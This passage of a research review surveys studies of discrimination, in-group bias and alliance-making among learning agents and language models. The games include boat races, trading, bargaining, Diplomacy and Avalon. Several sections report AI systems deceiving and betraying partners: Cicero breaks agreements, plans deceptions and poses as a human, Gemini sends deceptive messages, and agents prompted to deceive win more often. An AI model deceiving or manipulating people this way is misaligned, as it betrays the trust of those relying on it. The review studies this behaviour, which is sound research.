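*Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025), a later boat-race study by largely the same team, gives two reasons why agents trained to maximise reward earn less than they could. First, the best policy is hard to discover, because an agent has to watch three boats at once, memorise the paddlers' badges and find those paddlers again before the next race. Second, choosing by colour reinforces itself. An agent that has learned that purple partners are usually good mostly rows with them and seldom discovers which teal ones are good. If it tries a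 teal partner at random, it usually earns less, which discourages further attempts. A larger network might solve the first problem but would not automatically solve the second.

Memory again helped only a little. The learners rowed with their previous partner in about a third of races, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The researchers attribute even this difference to disqualifications, which leave fewer partners to choose from.

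They then made the relevant information easier to see by putting a crown on any player that had paddled for at least 75% of its rowing in the current race. In the strongest version, the crown stayed until players chose partners for the next race, so the learner did not have to remember anything. By the last race, these learners chose partners mainly by behaviour and earned more. The exception was the community in which colour predicted behaviour perfectly, where a crown added no information.

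This result fits statistical discrimination, since a pure taste for purple would have persisted despite the crowns. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that developers could add such signals to a finished system without retraining it, but their experiment does not test this because the learners had crowns throughout training. The crowns were also always accurate, and an agent that has learned to trust them would be easy to mislead with false ones. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines how language models weigh an individual's record against its group label.

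### Expectations that change behaviour

*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trading game in which the partners also learn, unlike the bots in the boat race, which could not change how they rowed. It found that discrimination can create the pattern it relies on. Agents collect wood or stone, and most are much better at one than the other. An agent can sell its goods only if a buyer, which is a separate neural network, correctly guesses which of the two it has brought. The buyer sees only a 16-digit code that identifies the agent.

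When the codes were random, the buyer learned each agent's skill individually, and its guesses were right 95% of the time. Three of the digits then became a group label. In a typical group, half the agents had one skill and a quarter had the other. The buyer still had enough information to recognise individuals, but it learned the group pattern first and began to expect wood from everyone in a woodcutters' group. Miners in that group could not sell their stone, so they increasingly cut wood, which they did badly, and this confirmed the buyer's expectation. The effect was stronger in larger populations because it takes longer to learn about each individual there, but no longer to learn the labels.

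Gelpí and colleagues next replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels, and the stereotyped behaviour grew stronger. Even a new, untrained buyer learned the old expectations, because the agents were by then behaving in line with them. Agents with the less common skill had earned less from the start, and by the end of the replacements total earnings had fallen too. The buyer belonged to neither group, so this is stereotyping without in-group favouritism.

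### One's own colour or the colour that cooperated

The boat race results are not evidence of in-group favouritism either. The discrimination index uses absolute differences, so it is the same whether a purple learner prefers purple or teal. However, a general preference for one's own colour should have appeared even in learners from the community where colour predicted nothing, and those learners leaned slightly towards choosing by behaviour in the last race. The other learners probably preferred whichever colour had cooperated in training, regardless of their own colour.

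Agents trained without human data can come to prefer their own colour. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue agents to collect coloured resources and then meet in pairs. Both agents in a pair earned more from meeting if they had collected more of the same resources. The agents' own colours had no effect on the reward. Each agent played about half its episodes only with its own colour and the rest in mixed groups, typically with six players of one colour and two of the other. At intervals, the researchers copied an agent, stopped the copy from learning, and let it choose between a motionless red partner and a motionless blue one.

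Red and blue agents each chose partners of their own colour. The bias was greatest when the groups never met, and shrank as the agents had more contact and more training. It was also smaller when the two groups were similar shades of purple. The bias was still very large when a wall separated the groups but they could see each other. It disappeared when most of the available partners were from the other group.

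Choosing partners of one's own colour might have helped if red agents had all learned to collect one resource and blue agents another, because members of the same group would then have matched better. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* describes simple reinforcement learners that use arbitrary markers in this way to settle on a convention, though the markers become irrelevant if one convention brings a higher reward than the other. To rule out group-specific conventions as the cause of the bias, Köster and colleagues repeated their experiment with only one resource in each episode. They attribute the bias to familiarity, since an agent has more practice with its own colour and so learns sooner that approaching it brings a reward.

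Familiarity also affected how well the agents told individuals apart. In one version, each agent had one distinctive pixel that identified it, and one member of each group was a poor partner because meeting it froze both agents for longer than usual. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the poor partner in their own group better than the one in the other group. So the difficulty in telling outsiders apart that Montrey and Shultz built into their model can also develop through lack of practice. Runs with a larger gap in recognition also tended to have a larger group bias (correlations of 0.63 and 0.58, over 13 runs each), but this does not establish which caused which.

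The agents had no human text to copy and gained nothing by favouring their own colour, so neither imitation nor strategy explains this bias. To an observer it would look like a taste, but it wasn't fixed, and it faded as the agents met outsiders and learned that they were equally rewarding. When the researchers placed an agent with equal experience of both colours among biased agents, it still had more encounters within its own group, because the other agents were also choosing partners.

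It is less clear that an agent's own colour matters at all, since agents in this experiment mostly grew up with others of their colour. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) has the same limitation. It describes artificial fish raised in two groups of four, one orange and one blue. The fish were rewarded only for encountering things they could not predict, which in an empty tank meant one another. When the researchers stopped the learning and offered a choice of shoals, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near their own group's colour. In an earlier experiment, live zebrafish preferred the colouring they had grown up with, whatever their own. The equivalent test for artificial agents would be to raise a blue agent among red ones.

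## Alliances among reinforcement-learning agents

In the boat race, an agent needs a partner only until the boat reaches the far bank. Allies have a harder task, because they must keep acting together against somebody else even when one of them could gain by betraying the rest. If the strategic explanation is right, agents that only maximise reward should discover alliances wherever these increase their reward. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI tested this around 2020. Agents given standard training usually failed to form alliances until the researchers changed the rules or the rewards.

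### The alliance dilemma

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so neither has a reason to cooperate. In a zero-sum game with three players, two can work together and gain what the third loses.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat each hold one chip. At the same moment, each must either give the chip to another player or throw it away. The player who ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If all three throw their chips away, they tie with none and get 1/3 each. If Ann and Ben give each other their chips while Cat throws hers away, Ann and Ben get 1/2 each and Cat gets nothing. But Ann does better still if she accepts Ben's chip and throws away her own, since she then wins the whole prize. As long as Cat throws her chip away, Ann's payoffs are as follows:

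| | Ben gives Ann his chip | Ben throws his chip away |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives Ben her chip | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ann throws her chip away | 1 | 1/3 |

In an alliance dilemma, two players gain by joining forces against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma inside a game whose total payoff never changes.

In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) review their team's research at DeepMind and report that independent learners failed to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition. An independent learner adjusts its behaviour according to its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. In the chip game, for example, if Ben gives Ann his chip with probability g, she expects g/2 from giving him hers and g + (1 − g)/3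 from throwing it away, which is 1/3 + g/6 more. Her reward therefore steers her away from the alliance whatever the value of g, and does so more strongly as Ben becomes more likely to give her his chip.

### Contracts between agents

The DeepMind team then let agents make contracts with one another. In the chip game, Ann and Ben could each propose that both give. If their proposals match, the contract binds them, so neither can betray the other. Ann then earns 1/2, compared with 1/3 without a contract. If Ben makes the matching proposal with probability h, proposing earns her h/2 + (1 − h)/3 on average. This is h/6 more than she gets without a contract, so she gains from proposing even if Ben rarely matches. Gemp and colleagues report that, with contracts available, the agents learned to discover alliances and enforce them.

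A contract can also leave betrayal possible but punish it. Ann would gain 1/2 by betraying Ben, so only a fine larger than that deters her. An agent that learns by trial and error has to break some contracts and be fined before it learns to keep them. The DeepMind team extended its contracts to cover a series of moves, but Baker (2020) points out in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that defining a contract over actions may be difficult in complex environments where cooperation takes a long sequence of them.

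These agents learned on their own that alliances were useful, but the researchers supplied the contracts that let them rely on an ally. The contracts don't favour any particular partner. Ann has as much reason to join Cat as to join Ben, so a player can be left out without any bias against them.

### Negotiated teams and the Shapley value

When several alliances are possible, agents also have to agree on how to divide the gains. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents' bargains with the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share.

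In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50, so any two parties can form one. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The second party to join always does this, and each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

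In general, for n agents, the value of agent i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of agents that joined before i, and v is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one. What counts is how often an agent is needed, and its weight matters only through that.

Bachrach and colleagues gave each of five agents a weight of around 6 and required a team to have a total weight of at least 15. In the Propose-Accept game, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and how to split the reward. If every member accepts, they receive their shares and the game ends. If anyone refuses, the game either moves to another round with a new random proposer or ends with no reward for anyone. In the other game, Team Patches, the agents move around a grid and state how much of the reward they want. They form a team when enough of them stand on the same coloured patch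 and their demands add up to no more than the reward.

Each agent learned independently from its own reward, without human data. For the main comparison, the researchers trained and tested the agents on 20 sets of weights. In both games, the agents' average shares were close to their Shapley values. In very unequal line-ups, strong agents got more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts.

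The pattern stayed the same when Bachrach and colleagues repeated the Propose-Accept experiment with every agent's Shapley value displayed, so it was not caused by agents misjudging their own strength. They suspect that learning itself is responsible, because every agent has to find a good strategy while the others keep changing theirs. The agents still bargained competently, and earned more than hand-written bots did in the same positions. A bot that used weights to decide what to offer and accept averaged 17.8% of the reward, and one that used Shapley values averaged 18.5%.

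Self-interest alone can explain shares of roughly this size. Suppose that two strong agents have a weight of 0.4 each, three weak agents have 0.2 each, and a team needs a total weight of 1 to earn a reward of 20 points. In the last round, any agent will accept a single point, because refusing leaves it with nothing. A strong proposer therefore picks a team with only two other members, gives them one point each and keeps 18. In earlier rounds, agents can work out what they would expect to get by waiting, and they will refuse anything less. Bachrach and colleagues worked backwards in this way through a ten-round game and found that each strong agent could expect 31.5% of the reward and each weak one 12.4%, compared with Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. A self-interested proposer chooses the winning team whose other members will accept the smallest total share, and picks at random if several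 teams tie.

Circumstances unrelated to weight also affected the bargains. In Team Patches, the heaviest agent's share fell sharply when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to form a team without it. An observer who saw only the outcome might conclude that the others were shunning it.

Agreements in both games were binding, so the agents could not accept a deal and then break it, as players of the board game Diplomacy can. Their success shows that agents can learn from reward alone whom to join and what to ask for, but it does not resolve the problem of trust when deals can be broken.

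### Random and uncertain loyalties

Baker, at OpenAI, looked for a way to train agents to trust each other without contracts. The method changed the agents' rewards during training but kept the rules of each game the same.

At the start of every training episode, a program divided the agents at random into groups, some of which might have only one member. Agents in the same group then shared rewards in random proportions. If agent j earned rⱼ in the game, agent i learned from the total

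Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's reward, and each agent's weights add up to 1. For example, an agent might draw 0.2 for itself and 0.6 for its only group-mate. After scaling, a quarter of its reward would come from its own success and three-quarters from its group-mate's.

The agents did not know these weights exactly. Each received its own noisy estimate of how much every agent cared about every other, and a measure of how unreliable that estimate was. So one agent could be fairly sure that another was a friend, while the other had almost no idea whether the first was. Baker reasoned that an agent unable to tell friend from foe has to watch what the other does and respond in kind. Afterwards, Baker tested the agents in the original game, where each cared only about its own reward and knew that the others did too.

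In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and defected more often against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This happened only when uncertainty differed between agents; when all of them received the same noisy estimates, they defected. Agents also failed to develop reciprocity when group members shared rewards almost equally and everyone knew it, which is how developers usually set up teams.

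Baker then tried a game called Prisoner's Buddy, in which each of five agents chooses another or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the one it chose gains 1. If Alice and Bob have been choosing each other and Alice switches to Eve, who chooses her back, while Bob still chooses Alice, then Alice gets 3 points and Bob loses 2. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and scored zero. Agents trained with random preferences paired off, and most pairs lasted for nearly the whole episode. The pairs were less stable when Baker made all the agents share rewards with one another during training instead of dividing them into groups.

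A more complicated game, Oasis, put three agents in a simulated physical world with enough food for two. They could eat, move and attack, and an agent that died returned after 100 time steps. Among selfishly trained agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. With random preferences and enough uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food. The pair still controlled the food less reliably than agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two against one. Learning was also slow, as a thousand rounds of training took about 3.8 million episodes.

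These agents formed teams even when tested with purely selfish rewards. But they had learned to cooperate in training episodes where group-mates' success counted as their own. That training rewarded them for favouring their group, although the group changed each episode. The tests do not show whether their alliances would have survived further training on selfish rewards alone.

### Varied opponents

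More recent work suggests that altered rewards are not essential. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise only their own rewards in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could use the whole history of the current game to choose its next move. It played half its games against another learner and half against simple players that cooperated with fixed probabilities, such as 70% after both sides had cooperated. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms.

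Weis and colleagues studied step by step how agents learn to cooperate. An agent trained against many kinds of opponent learns to identify its opponent during the game and adapt. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the opponent rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and takes the larger share of the gains. A new agent trained against an adaptable one learned to extort it. When the researchers then set two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation, and further training strengthened this change until both cooperated.

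Without the simple players, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers told each learner whom it was facing, including whether the opponent was a fellow learner. Knowing this did not make agents more generous towards fellow learners, and cooperation disappeared once they no longer needed to judge opponents by their behaviour.

This result strengthens the strategic explanation for cooperation, because self-interest was enough to produce cooperation once the agents had a suitable range of opponents. It is weaker evidence about alliances, because the game had only two players, so there was no outsider to exclude and no choice of partner.

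### Teams built by a designer

Some work on "coalitions" among learning agents is instead about how to divide up an existing team. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained agents that all worked for a single team reward. Because that reward does not show which agents contributed to a success, the algorithm has to divide the credit among them before they can learn from it.

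Li and colleagues based this division on the nucleolus, another concept from the theory of bargaining. For any coalition C, the excess is what its members could earn on their own minus what they receive under the current division:

e(C, x) = u(C) − Σ xᵢ, summed over the members of C

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, let the prize for forming a government be 1. If two parties take 1/2 each, the third could team up with either of them to win the whole prize. That pair would win 1/2 more than it now receives, so its excess is 1/2. An equal split gives every pair an excess of 1/3, and any other division gives some pair a larger one. The equal split is therefore the nucleolus, but any two parties would still gain by breaking away. The nucleolus minimises this gain and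 can eliminate it only if there is a division that no coalition would gain by leaving. Li and colleagues' description of their coalitions as stable depends on such a division existing.

They tested the method in StarCraft, a video game of combat between armies, and counted units as a coalition if the units were working on the same subtask, such as attacking the same enemy. In one battle of three units against five, one unit drew the enemy's fire while the other two killed an opponent, and the survivors later regrouped. On the hardest map, the method won more than 90% of battles, while the best of four alternatives won nearly 80% and the others never passed 20%. The method also learned quickly in a simpler hunting game, although one of the alternatives eventually performed better there.

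The unit that draws fire gets all its reward from the team's success, so it cannot gain by changing sides, and it is not loyal in the sense that one person is loyal to another. Its coalition is a division of labour among agents whose designer had already put them on the same team. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) instead considers games where each agent chooses which coalitions to join and may belong to several at once. A set of coalitions is Nash stable if no agent would gain by changing its own choice. The model takes as fixed how much any two agents benefit from each other's company, so it can predict which groups these preferences produce but cannot explain why agents prefer their own group.

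### Loyalty that the payoffs do not justify

None of these experiments tested whether allies favoured one another more than their rewards could explain. The pairs in Prisoner's Buddy had a selfish reason to stay together, because a traitor gains only one extra point in the first round and may then be left without a partner. In Oasis, the two allies attacked the third agent when there was not enough food for three. A test for out-group hostility could add enough food for all three to live comfortably and check whether the attacks continued. Bachrach and colleagues' agents departed from the predicted shares, but the departures depended on an agent's strength, and the agents had no lasting groups to favour.

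Simulated markets come closer to such a test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Each seller chose among 15 prices, knew both sellers' previous prices and learned only from its own profit. The sellers had no contracts and no share in each other's profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.668. Since a high price also benefits the rival, the sellers were in effect cooperating at their customers' expense.

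The usual explanation has been that the sellers punish each other for undercutting. In an earlier study, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and then both returned to their old prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in nearly every pair. But the rival usually also cut its price when a seller was forced to raise its own, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. In 914 of the pairs, the sellers would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

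The threat was also too weak. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation, which the sellers had never found, would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. It also proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning keeps prices high among any number of firms.

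These sellers treated their partners better than self-interest required, but did not do the same for strangers. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and matched sellers from different training runs, the average on the price scale fell from 0.669 to 0.134. A seller saw only prices, so it could not tell its old partner from a new one, although the result resembles in-group favouritism. Its habits suited its old partner's prices, and a stranger's prices led it into situations where those habits no longer produced cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues that supports this reading, in which cooperation carried over to new partners when each seller could see only its own last price.

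## Coalitions in Diplomacy and other negotiation games

Players of the board game Diplomacy, unlike the simulated sellers, can talk to each other and choose their partners. Only the other players' reactions hold them to their promises. Researchers have written programs for the game since the 1980s, and it has become a standard test of how artificial agents make and break alliances.

### Why Diplomacy suits the question

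In Diplomacy, seven players each control a country on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins, as *Should I Trust You?* (2025) explains. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can dislodge another of equal strength only if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. A player without allies makes little progress. Because everyone moves at once, players learn whether a neighbour kept a promise of support only when it is too late to change plans.

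Only one player can reach 18 centres, so any alliance that aims at outright victory must end in betrayal or in one ally's defeat. This is the alliance dilemma of the chip game, spread over many turns. Diplomacy can also be played without negotiation, which lets researchers measure what negotiation adds.

### Agents that sign contracts

DeepMind had already found that simple learning agents needed contracts to form alliances. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) added contracts to agents that could play Diplomacy without communication. Their neural networks suggest likely moves and estimate each player's chance of winning. The networks first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning.

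The researchers tried two kinds of contract, both lasting one turn. Under the first, two agents that both propose peace may not attack each other or help anyone else attack either of them. Under the second, an agent can offer each of the others a contract that sets all the orders both of them will give that turn. Each agent then picks one of the offers it has made or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties pick the same one. If an offer favours its proposer too much, the other agent will probably pick a better one from someone else.

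To find good contracts of the second kind, an agent simulates the next turn under many possible deals and looks for a high value of

(Vᵢ − dᵢ)(Vⱼ − dⱼ)

where V is an agent's estimated chance of winning with the deal and d its chance without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which favours deals that help both sides. For example, a deal that adds 6 percentage points to one agent's chance and 2 to the other's scores 12, while one that adds 4 to each scores 16.

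When contracts were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that used the same networks but did not negotiate. Peace contracts alone gave an advantage of up to 56%. When agents could break contracts, a "deviator" assumed its partner would keep the contract and chose its own best move regardless of what it had agreed. The most capable deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

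Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others also punished it by choosing moves that raised their own chance of winning and lowered the deviator's, weighting the two equally. When punishers outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishers.

Finally, the researchers designed a deviator that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from betrayal was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six punishers. With peace contracts, the best version kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. In the few games where it betrayed someone, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average, and won 53.1% of those games.

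Human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. The tuned agent settled on similar timing because it won more games that way, which supports the strategic explanation. But only the timing of the first betrayal was tuned, and the researchers had written the rest of the rule. They had also programmed the punishment. Because punishing lowers the punisher's own chances, Kramár and colleagues warn that agents free to learn might stop doing it.

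### Cicero and its allies

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with people in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero inferred from its conversations what the other players believed and intended, and that its language model wrote messages to support the moves it planned. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) attributes this success mainly to better strategy, not better communication.

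Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful, and claimed that it would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing game transcripts in which Cicero broke agreements, planned deceptions, and turned on its allies once the alliances no longer helped it win. Cicero also led one player to believe that it was a human with a girlfriend.

An agent that ties its messages to its planned moves can still be a disloyal ally. Cicero can make a promise that matches its current plan, then break it the next turn when it finds a better one. That could explain many of the broken agreements without any intention to deceive, though not the deceptions Cicero planned in advance. Whether or not it intended to deceive, Cicero seems to have kept its alliances only as long as they were useful.

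### Language models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) instead described the board in text so that ordinary language models could play. Each tested model played 20 games, always as France, against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small, with three rounds of messages in each negotiation.

For four of the models, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify France's promises in eight games and check them against its next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. The rate depended heavily on what the model had promised:

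| Promise broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have restricted them most, but many of these apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving another player alone, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, support orders were often invalid, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise.

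The models also broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. This looks more like calculation, although a promise not to attack a distant country is easier to keep anyway. As a country gained supply centres, its relations with the others deteriorated steeply for every model except Claude Opus 4. Players seeking an advantage would also behave this way, because weaker players benefit from uniting against a leader.

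OpenAI's o3, the highest scorer, stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that it was reluctant to take territory from its friends, so they repeated the games without negotiation. Its lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points with negotiation to 3.1 without it. This is the best sign of loyalty in the study, but a weak one. Judging by the p-values for the two leads (0.79 and 0.021), the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

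Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, set seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 against each other in a Diplomacy variant based on ancient China. The agents played 61 games and kept notes from one game to the next. Chan analysed the weakest state's 228 orders in the 11 games of the control condition and found that only 3.9% supported another player, while 44.3% were orders to hold its position. So this agent, at least, gave its rivals little practical help, even though they all ran on the same model and could remember earlier games.

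### What deals are worth in a conquest game

Success in Diplomacy depends heavily on planning, which can hide differences in how well players negotiate. *Cooperate to Compete*, by O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and the first to conquer two secretly assigned regions wins. Once per turn, a player can start a private conversation of up to eight messages, but any deals players make are not binding. Players can also strengthen an opponent by placing troops on its territory.

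The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 82 of the games, one of 40 human participants played against three models. They then repeated the same starting positions with models only:

| | People | Average of the models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
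| Promises of troops per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The models made deals more readily than people and promised troops to opponents at least six times as often. They also kept slightly more of their agreements than people did, although the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini. Gemini kept most of its agreements but, judging by its private reasoning, sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations. Both people and Gemini were more willing than the average model to attack someone they had negotiated with.

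Alliances could change quickly. In one game, Yellow allied with Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, accepted its support again, and then betrayed it to win on turn 17.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed the conditions for one agent at a time, using 162 starting positions. The agent normally won 22.2% of games. Without negotiation it won 12.3%, so deals were valuable. When told to deal with only one opponent, it kept more of its agreements (77.0%, up from 70.6%) but won 16.7% of games, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). When told to deceive where necessary, it kept 62.2% of its agreements and won 32.7% of games.

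So the models would have done better by being less faithful, at least against these opponents. DeepMind's deviators also did well until others punished them, and deceit might be less effective in this game too if the other players retaliated. The agents were also instructed to form alliances, so the alliances they formed are weak evidence of their own tendencies.

John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950 so that a player has to betray an ally to win. *Deception Scales* reports on games among four models. GPT-OSS proposed 156 alliances and won 10% of the long games with conversation, while Gemini proposed 23 and won 90%. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes a follow-up in which 605 people played against the models and won 88.4% of the time. The deceit that beat other models rarely worked on people. The game can't be used to test whether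 a model would otherwise have stayed loyal, because a player who stays loyal loses.

### Coalitions that nobody wants to leave

Coalitions can also last without promises if no member would prefer another group. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested this in 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which are all several generations old. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition of k agents was worth

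v = m − 0.15 × k^1.3

where m is the average of the best score its members have in each skill, and the second term is the cost of coordination. Members shared the value equally.

The researchers judged Nash stability by the agents' stated preferences. With an ordinary prompt, the coalitions were stable in 41.8% of episodes. The share rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the prompt guided them through comparing coalitions.

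These figures measure whether agents were content with their coalitions, not whether they gained from them. In Guo and colleagues' example, two agents have scores of (0.68, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.65, 0.30), and taking the higher score in each position gives (0.68, 0.65, 0.40). The coalition is therefore worth 0.21, or about 0.10 per agent, whereas by the same formula each would earn about 0.30 alone.

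Under the formula, at least one member of every coalition would earn more alone, because the coalition's best scores can never average more than the sum of its members' own averages, and the coordination cost per member rises with size. An agent that stays may be loyal, but it may also have misjudged its interests or simply like working in a team, and the stability figures can't be used to tell which.

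### Reputation from one game to the next

In most of these experiments, agents began each game without a shared past. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, gave copies of GPT-5.1 a memory of earlier games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players and one good player, Merlin, know who is evil. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on the team. Evil players on the team can secretly make the mission fail. Evil wins if three missions fail, and good wins if three succeed, unless an evil player then identifies Merlin.

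Ellawela ran 188 games. In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games with randomly assigned roles. All roles were revealed after each game, and the agents wrote notes about one another to read before later games. They referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Their descriptions of a player depended on the role that player had held. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil.

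After 20 games, Ellawela counted the favourable words in the notes about each agent. Over the next 30 games, the two agents with the best reputations had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for the two with the worst. Excluding the times when leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38%.

It is unclear whether reputation caused this difference. An agent that happened to be good more often in the first 20 games would have received more favourable words, and the models may also have preferred certain names or positions in the list of players. If reputation was the cause, the agents were wrong to trust others for having been good before, because roles were random. Bob himself warned against this in game 35. Remembering how an agent plays could still help reveal its role. Evil won 40 of 60 games when agents had memories and 48 of 60 when they did not, but with so few games,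 this difference could be due to chance.

Evil players also built trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed. They did this in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, and in 27 of 76 when it had a low one. More reasoning may make agents better at choosing when to betray, although 12 games is a small sample.

### Advantage, loyalty and imitation

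The best evidence that agents base these alliances on advantage comes from DeepMind's tuned deviator and from Cicero's transcripts. Language models are less consistent. They often break promises, but they also help opponents and keep agreements when deceit would win them more games. This cooperation isn't necessarily loyalty. Developers train language models to be helpful, and a model that gives troops to anyone who asks isn't favouring its allies. The models may also cooperate simply because they play badly.

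A direct test of loyalty would compare an ally with an outsider in the same position. Duffy and colleagues can replay a single moment of a Diplomacy game dozens of times, which would make this test practical. For example, a model playing France might be able to capture a supply centre from either of two equally weak neighbours, one of which had been its ally. The researchers could swap which neighbour had been the ally and keep the board the same. If the model usually spared its former ally, even when neither neighbour could help or harm it again, strategic advantage would not explain the favouritism.

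Even this result would not show where the favouritism came from. The networks behind DeepMind's agents were first trained to imitate human games, Cicero also learned from human play, and language models were very probably trained on advice about when to betray an ally in Diplomacy. A model that drops a useless ally may have worked out that doing so helps it win, or it may be copying human players who worked this out. Changing the incentives does not distinguish these explanations, because good human players also respond to incentives.

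*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in silent Diplomacy, Meta's Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid. In one game it entered an Austrian home centre early on, which people would often treat as an act of war. It probably didn't copy such moves directly from people. But alliances and late betrayals are common among people, so finding them in a system that has learned from people is not evidence for or against imitation. If agents that learned Diplomacy with no human data also formed alliances and betrayed them late, imitation would not be needed to explain the pattern.

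## Sentence-completion tests and the influence of training data

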